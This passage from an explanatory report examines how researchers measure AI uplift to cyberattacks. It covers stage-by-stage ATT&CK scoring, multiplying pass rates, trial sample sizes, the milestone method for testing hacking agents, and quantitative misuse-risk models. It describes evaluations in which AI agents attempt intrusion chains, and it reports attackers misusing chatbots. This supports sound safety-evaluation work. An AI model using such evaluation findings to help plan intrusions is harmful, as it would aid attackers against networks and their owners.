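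The cut-off also exaggerates the change. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but plausible figure, then a rise of about 6 points in the average would produce the whole jump from 33 to 56 per cent. Six points out of 100 is a real increase, but it sounds much less alarming than that jump. Some of the increase could also come from better models, since an account gets more points when the model can contribute more to the same harm. Attackers would then be getting more help without having changed what they do.

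### Frequent use and time saved

There are several reasons to doubt that the stages where attackers use AI most are the stages where it helps them most. If they were the same, researchers could take their weights, or even their expected results, from the records of banned accounts.

People use a tool more often for tasks that come up more often. An attacker who saves a month on a single exploit may leave very few records, compared with hundreds from one who saves ten minutes on a script every day. Lateral movement is rare partly because few attackers get that far. Anthropic reports that 6.5 per cent of all accounts used Claude for it, but a more useful figure would be the share among accounts that had broken into a network with other machines to reach. If only 100 accounts had done that, more than half of them used Claude for lateral movement.

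Refusals also distort the counts. Anthropic now blocks requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft on its most capable models, so recorded cases of exfiltration may fall even as the models become better at it.

The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch, including any who used a rival's model or ran one on their own computers. Google's report, for example, describes a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google's analysts concluded from the style of the code that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They do not believe the model was Gemini, so Google would not have learned of the case from its own banned accounts. The exploit got around two-factor authentication but worked only for someone who already had a valid password, so even if AI saved the attackers months of work, they still had to get the password some other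 way.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that attackers were getting productivity gains from AI in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. That is more relevant here than a count of how often attackers use AI. But nobody can watch the same criminal attempt the same job with and without AI, so stage-by-stage measurements have to come from experiments such as RAND's, where novices gained most on the first questions.

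### When the bottleneck moves

Cost weights also go out of date. In the invented website theft, exploitation and lateral movement each take 40 of the 100 hours. Suppose a new model cuts exploitation to 4 hours and changes nothing else. The attack now takes 64 hours, and lateral movement takes up 63 per cent of the time instead of 40 per cent. If the next model halves the time for exploitation, it saves 2 of the 64 hours, or 3 per cent, but this would count as a 20 per cent saving under the old weights.

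Economists have the same difficulty when they measure inflation, so they update their baskets of goods. Rodriguez and colleagues intended to do the same, and the speed of change in their own tests suggests they would have to do it often. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 12 hard challenges at the start of 2025, and by November Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of them.

The categories go out of date, as the costs do. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in Anthropic's data, but MITRE has split it in two. Anyone repeating the study with the current catalogue would have to divide those observations before comparing the two years. An experiment that weights its stages by cost should state the date of its weights as well as the attack they describe.

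## Whether gains at single stages predict a finished intrusion

Making one stage easier leads to more break-ins only if attackers also get through the other stages. Researchers can rarely observe this directly in experiments because so few participants finish. They usually have to calculate how a gain at one stage affects the chance of finishing the whole intrusion, and the simplest way is to multiply the stages' pass rates.

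### Multiplying the pass rates

Suppose that 90 per cent of people without AI pass reconnaissance. Of those who start exploitation, 60 per cent pass, and the pass rates for privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration are 50, 50 and 30 per cent. The share who finish is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0405

or about 4.1 per cent. If an AI brought everybody through reconnaissance and changed nothing else, 4.5 per cent would finish. If it doubled the pass rate for exfiltration instead, 8.1 per cent would.

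In this model, raising any stage's pass rate by a tenth of its value raises completion by a tenth, wherever the stage is in the chain. Reconnaissance can improve by a factor of at most 1.1 (1/0.9), while exfiltration can improve by a factor of 3.3. Gains at different stages multiply, so an AI that raised all five pass rates by a tenth would raise completion by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), compared with about 11 per cent for perfect help with reconnaissance alone.

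This is a good argument for concentrating on the stages where most people fail. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend, after their trial at RAND, measuring the bottleneck tasks where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

### How many finishers a trial needs

RAND's trial had about 78 people in each arm. The table shows how many people out of 78 would finish each version of the invented chain, and how many people each arm would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain.

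| Version | Share who finish | Finishers out of 78 | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.1% | 3.2 | |
| AI perfects reconnaissance | 4.5% | 3.5 | About 32,000 |
| AI raises every pass rate by a tenth | 6.5% | 5.1 | About 1,300 |
| AI doubles the pass rate for exfiltration | 8.1% | 6.3 | About 540 |

The last column uses a standard approximation. If p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates in the two arms, each arm needs

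n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², for the usual 5 per cent threshold and an 80 per cent chance of success. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of people.

With 78 people per arm, a trial analyzed with Fisher's exact test would detect the doubling only about one time in ten. If 3 people finished in the control arm, 11 would have to finish in the AI arm for the difference to be significant.

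The gain in reconnaissance, by contrast, would be easy to see. About 70 people in the control arm would pass that stage, compared with all 78 in the AI arm, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1 per cent of the time. The trial would therefore detect the AI that adds less than half a percentage point to completion but usually miss the one that adds four points. Scoring exfiltration separately wouldn't help much, because only 10 or 11 people in each arm would get far enough to attempt it.

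Researchers could start everyone at exfiltration, on a network that somebody else has already broken into. If the pass rates were still 30 and 60 per cent, about 40 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference. But the 30 per cent rate was for people who had got through four earlier stages, and a random group of volunteers would probably do worse.

### When some people are better than others

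So far the AI has changed one pass rate and left the others alone. This is a poor assumption if people differ in skill.

Suppose an attack has three stages, and half the participants are strong and half weak. Strong participants always pass the first stage and pass each later stage 80 per cent of the time. Weak participants pass the first stage 20 per cent of the time and each later stage 10 per cent of the time. An AI then raises the weak participants' chance of passing the first stage to 80 per cent and changes nothing else.

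| Share of everyone in the arm | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed stage one | 60% | 90% |
| Passed stage two | 41% | 44% |
| Finished | 32.1% | 32.4% |

The share who pass the first stage rises by half, but the share who finish hardly changes, because nearly all the additional people who pass the first stage fail at the second. If the later pass rates had stayed the same, the share who finish would also have risen by half, to 48 per cent. A trial of RAND's size would find that about 70 people passed the first stage with AI and 47 without it, a highly significant gain, but that about 25 finished in each arm.

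Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that multiplying the stages' pass rates is an application of the chain rule of probability, as long as each rate is conditional on success at the earlier stages. The AI arm's own pass rates of 90, 49 and 74 per cent give the correct product, 32.4 per cent. The error comes from multiplying the AI arm's first pass rate by the control arm's later ones, 68 and 78 per cent.

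These numbers are extreme. If the weak participants could pass each later stage half the time, completion would rise from 34.5 to 42 per cent. This gain is less than half of what the simple model predicts. Separating novices from technical people, as RAND did, reduces the problem, although novices also differ from one another.

### Estimating completion from milestones

Researchers who test AI agents face a similar problem when an agent almost never completes a task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method, which divides a task into steps and starts the agent several times at each step, from a state prepared as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Multiplying the success rates on each step gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

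The method can save a lot of computing. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 30 per cent of the time, and so completes 0.81 per cent of its attempts. If researchers run 100 full attempts, there is a 44 per cent chance that all of them will fail. If they instead run 25 attempts at each milestone, they can expect seven or eight successes at each, and the typical error of the estimated completion rate falls from about 111 to 65 per cent of the true value.

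Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks. These were mostly general problems in using a computer, reasoning and mathematics, and none of the team's conclusions came from hacking. They ran 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, using GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. They then graded the complete attempts in two ways:

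- **Every step counts.** The agent had to submit the right answer for every milestone, in order. For nine of the ten tasks, the true success rate was within the milestone method's margin of error.
- **Only the final answer counts.** For seven of the ten tasks, the true success rate was outside the margin of error, and the method consistently estimated too low.

The method's estimates were too low because it counts only attempts that pass through the chosen milestones, and agents found other ways to reach the answer. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be greater in complex real-world tasks. This probably applies to hacking, since agents skipped the opening of the attack in AISI's "Zero Energy" range.

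The method would understate the uplift from an AI that is good at finding shortcuts, because the AI-assisted arm would lose more credit than the control arm. The ratio between the arms would be right only if the method underestimated both by the same factor.

Phuong and colleagues also estimated the chance of success on tasks where the agent could not get past a milestone. A human expert looked through the agent's possible next actions, starting with the one the model considered most likely, and picked the first that would make progress. If the expert picked the action in position i, the method multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even an agent whose first choice was always right therefore had its estimate halved at every step, leaving at most 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little relation to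 the agents' actual success rates, so they seem to be of little use for measuring uplift.

### Why the method suits agents better than people

In the milestone method, researchers can start every test from the same human-prepared "golden" state, or from a state the agent reached by itself in an earlier attempt, as Højmark and colleagues did. For an agent, the second option comes close to continuing the original attempt, since the same model does the work each time.

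Starting a participant at a later stage gives them the machine's state but not the skill of the people who would normally reach that stage. If researchers started everyone in the mixed group at each stage in turn, the pass rates would be 60, 45 and 45 per cent, because the weak participants would attempt every stage. Multiplying these rates gives 12 per cent, but 32 per cent of the group would finish a normal trial. With AI at the first stage, the product would rise to 18 per cent. The method would therefore underestimate how often people finish and also predict a 50 per cent gain in completion that would not occur.

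Agents can have a milder version of the same problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden common cause. Suppose one attack campaign in ten goes well throughout and the other nine go badly throughout, perhaps depending on whether the agent adopts a good plan at the start. An agent tested at each of two milestones, in a new campaign each time, passes each test 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a predicted success rate of 1 per cent, but 10 per cent of campaigns actually succeed. If the task is easy enough for a few complete attempts to succeed, researchers can check for this by running some and comparing their success rate with the prediction.

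### What a failed attempt costs

Real attackers can try more than once, so the chance of a finished intrusion also depends on what they lose when they fail. A stolen password may still work after a failed attempt to reach the next machine, or the attempt may set off an alarm and get the attacker removed from the network.

Suppose an attacker passes each of four stages 5 per cent of the time and can make 20 attempts, each at one stage. If they keep their progress after a failure, they need any four successes, and their chance of finishing is 1.6 per cent. If every failure sends them back to the beginning, they need four successes in a row, and their chance is about 0.01 per cent. An attacker who keeps their progress is therefore roughly 150 times as likely to finish as one who doesn't, even with identical pass rates at each stage.

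Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this idea to reanalyse a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which an agent had failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in an AI research task. Phuong and colleagues had estimated that the chance of completing the task in one full attempt was below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence.

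| What a failure costs | Attempts covered by the ten failures at each milestone |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 (185 with a more exact calculation) |
| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

The number of tests needed for this kind of reassurance also grows much faster with the number of attempts allowed if failures don't erase the attacker's progress. For a chain of four milestones, allowing 16 times as many attempts requires about twice as many tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 times as many if they erase none. To show that a million attempts have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, researchers would need about 1,200 failed tests in the first case and 16 million in the second, which is more than any laboratory will run.

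These guarantees assume that the attacker has no other route and is never more likely to pass a milestone in a real campaign than in the test. The tests do not check these assumptions, and the hidden common cause in the previous example violates the second.

Most uplift trials provide little evidence on whether gains at single stages predict a finished intrusion, because their targets have no defenders to remove intruders. Participants in RAND's trial could keep trying until their eight hours ran out. Their results better reflect attacks in which a failed attempt only wastes time, and would probably overstate how often the same people would finish against an alert security team.

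### Risk models that multiply ATT&CK tactics

Some researchers multiply stage probabilities to estimate the damage that AI could do in the real world. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading intelligence services. Each model multiplies four quantities:

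expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each necessary ATT&CK tactic. The team assumed that an attacker either succeeds or fails at each tactic and must succeed at all of them. They acknowledge that real attackers can partly succeed, for example by mapping only part of a network.

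The numbers come from estimates rather than uplift trials. For one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain benchmark tasks. For the other eight, a language model made the estimates by playing several invented experts. When tested on the ransomware model, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower.

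The experts had to estimate the chance that attackers who had succeeded at one tactic would succeed at the next, which was difficult because AI changes which attackers get that far. In the mixed-skill example, an expert would have to realise that the pass rate at the second stage falls from 68 to 49 per cent, although the AI makes nobody worse at it. An expert who left it at 68 per cent, or raised it because AI is helpful, would overestimate completion. Murray and colleagues reduce this risk by building separate models for attackers of different ability, which seems the right approach. Anterola and colleagues use one set of stage probabilities for all attackers and acknowledge that they ignore correlations between stages.

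Murray and colleagues also divided the credit for the increase in success among the tactics. When the probability of overall success is the product of the tactics' probabilities, each tactic's credit is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which its probability rose. If an AI raised the probability for reconnaissance from 0.9 to 1 and doubled the probability for exfiltration in the chain of five stages, the logarithms would be ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, for reconnaissance and ln(2), or 0.69, for exfiltration, so exfiltration would get 87 per cent of the credit.

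The results are not consistent enough to show which tactics matter most. The summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics with the most uplift, but the detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. In some models, Initial Access got negative credit. Two of the nine models predict less damage when attackers use current AI. The team thinks this is partly because the language model gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than the original estimates. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

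Anterola and colleagues allow for alternative routes at the first step. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting in by phishing and a 20 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent. Counting both routes avoids part of the underestimate that Højmark and colleagues found, but the calculation assumes the routes are independent, and an attacker who is bad at phishing may well be bad at exploiting flaws too.

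### The cases side by side

The experiments differ in who or what they scored, how much of an intrusion they covered and what they compared.

| Study | Unit scored | Stages covered | Where the gains fell | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues (Meta, 2024) | A person with a chatbot | Reconnaissance to administrator rights on one machine | Novices passed 39 checkpoints against 32, perhaps through practice | No novice finished, with or without AI |
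| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND's trial) | A person with a chatbot | Three attack chains | The first questions, for novices | Generally no significant gain |
| Sperisen and colleagues (RAND's retest) | An agent | The same challenges | Every stage | Every challenge solved |
| Meta's test of Code World Model | An agent, with failed steps filled in | Steps on ten practice machines | Four models completed 41 to 54% of the steps | No machine fully compromised |
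| AISI's "The Last Ones" | An agent | 32 steps, from inside a network to full control | From 16 steps on average with Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview | From 0 to 3 of 10 attempts |
| Yang and colleagues (PentestEval) | A GPT-4o pipeline | Finding weaknesses to running commands on a website | The experts' list of weaknesses gave the largest single gain | From 31 to 67% once experts had done everything except the exploits |

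Only the first two rows compare people with and without AI, and too few people in either trial finished the intrusion to test whether gains at single stages predict completion.

In the AISI row, the model that completed more steps also finished more often, which looks like the best evidence for stage scores. The two measures are bound to agree to some extent, though, because the average of 22 steps includes the three finished attacks.

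PentestEval comes closest to testing whether gains at single stages predict a finished intrusion. Yang and colleagues measured completion as experts took over one stage after another, and the lowest-scoring of those stages was not the one where the change raised completion most. However, replacing a model's work with an expert's is different from giving a person access to AI.

### Data that would validate a stage score

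Checking whether people who pass a stage are more likely to finish is not enough to validate the stage score. In the mixed group without AI, 54 per cent of those who pass the first stage finish, compared with none of those who fail it. Yet the AI's large gain at that stage adds almost nothing to completion.

Doctors have the same difficulty when they judge cancer drugs by whether tumours shrink. Even if patients whose tumours shrink live longer, a drug that shrinks tumours may not extend life. Doctors need to know whether drugs that shrink tumours more also extend life more. Similarly, uplift researchers need to compare the AI's effect on a stage with its effect on completing the intrusion, across several trials with different AI systems and targets.

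The targets would have to be easy enough for a fair number of people to finish. If 30 per cent finished and each arm had 78 people, the standard error of the uplift in completion would be about 7 percentage points, so gains of less than about 14 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. A useful comparison would therefore take many trials or much larger ones. RAND's trial could provide six pairs of effects, from three chains and two skill groups, but the floor effect makes most of them uninformative.

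A more efficient design would vary when people have the AI. Researchers could randomly assign participants to have it at no stage, only at the first stage, only at the later stages, or at every stage. Suppose the AI raises the weak participants' chance of success to 80 per cent at every stage where they can use it, and the strong ones gain nothing.

| When people have the AI | Passed stage one | Finished |
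|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 32.1% |
| First stage only | 90% | 32.4% |
| Later stages only | 60% | 38.4% |
| Throughout | 90% | 57.6% |

The two partial forms of help add 0.3 and 6.3 percentage points separately, and 25.5 together. The first-stage gain matters a great deal, but only if the AI can also help the newcomers with the later stages. Stage scores from an ordinary two-arm trial could not separate the two effects, because everyone in the AI arm would have the AI throughout. About 57 people per group would be enough to distinguish the second row from the last, but a real chatbot's weaker effects would require more.

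Researchers could also let people continue after the time limit. A team that treats participants' reaching lateral movement within eight hours as a sign that they would eventually finish the intrusion could invite them back for another day and count how many do. That would cost much less than a new trial and would help distinguish people who were slow from people who were stuck.

For agents, the evidence is easier to collect. Evaluators could test many models on separate stages and on complete attacks, then see whether the models that score higher on the stages also do better on the complete attacks. *CyScenarioBench*, a draft by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, describes a benchmark with three levels: single tasks, sequences of steps and full campaigns. The company claims that a model can be good at reconnaissance, exploitation and privilege escalation separately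 and still fail completely at combining them. This is plausible, but the draft gives no results. If Irregular published each model's scores at all three levels, others could see how often this happens.

Researchers could use records of real attacks to test whether laboratory results carry over. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. It could show, for example, whether people who ask for help with lateral movement are more likely to steal data later than people who ask only about scanning. But failed attacks would be under-represented. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers mostly reveal their successes and that victims may hide attacks or never notice them, so it is hard to know how many attempts each success took.

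Murray and colleagues would ideally replace their experts' estimates with controlled uplift studies, but they explain why this will never be possible in every case. Nobody can run a realistic trial of leading intelligence services attacking espionage targets, and a trial can only test AI systems that already exist. Researchers will therefore have to rely to some extent on stage scores and judgement.

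### Why stage gains can matter when nobody finishes

When 0 of 78 people in a trial finish, the true completion rate could still be as high as about 3.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Gains too small for a trial to detect can also be costly in the real world. For stolen passwords and account takeovers, Anterola and colleagues use illustrative figures of 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and 10,000 dollars of damage per success. If AI raised the success rate to 11.1 per cent, the same proportional gain as perfecting reconnaissance in the first example, the damage would rise by about 9 billion dollars a year.

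Attackers can also divide the work. The models by Murray and colleagues include "initial access brokers", criminals who steal login details and sell them to others, who may use them for ransomware. A broker never has to move through the victim's network. In the mixed group, the AI gets 30 more people in every 100 through the first stage, but almost none of them can finish alone. If they sold their access to strong attackers, who complete the remaining two stages 64 per cent of the time, about 19 more intrusions would be finished. The simple model predicted 16, which is badly wrong for people working alone but roughly right if they can sell their access.

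Unfinished intrusions can do damage too. Murray and colleagues count the cost of removing a broker's malware from a company's computers, even before anyone uses the stolen passwords. Attackers who keep their access can also wait for better tools, so a gain at the first stage could become more valuable when a later AI model helps with the remaining stages.

The strength of these arguments depends on facts about attackers that uplift trials don't measure. The figure of 19 extra intrusions rests on the assumption that skilled attackers are short of networks to attack. If they already have access to more networks than they have time to exploit, the extra access might add nothing. Murray and colleagues had to assume how often stolen passwords lead to successful attacks, and the value of an early-stage gain depends heavily on that rate.
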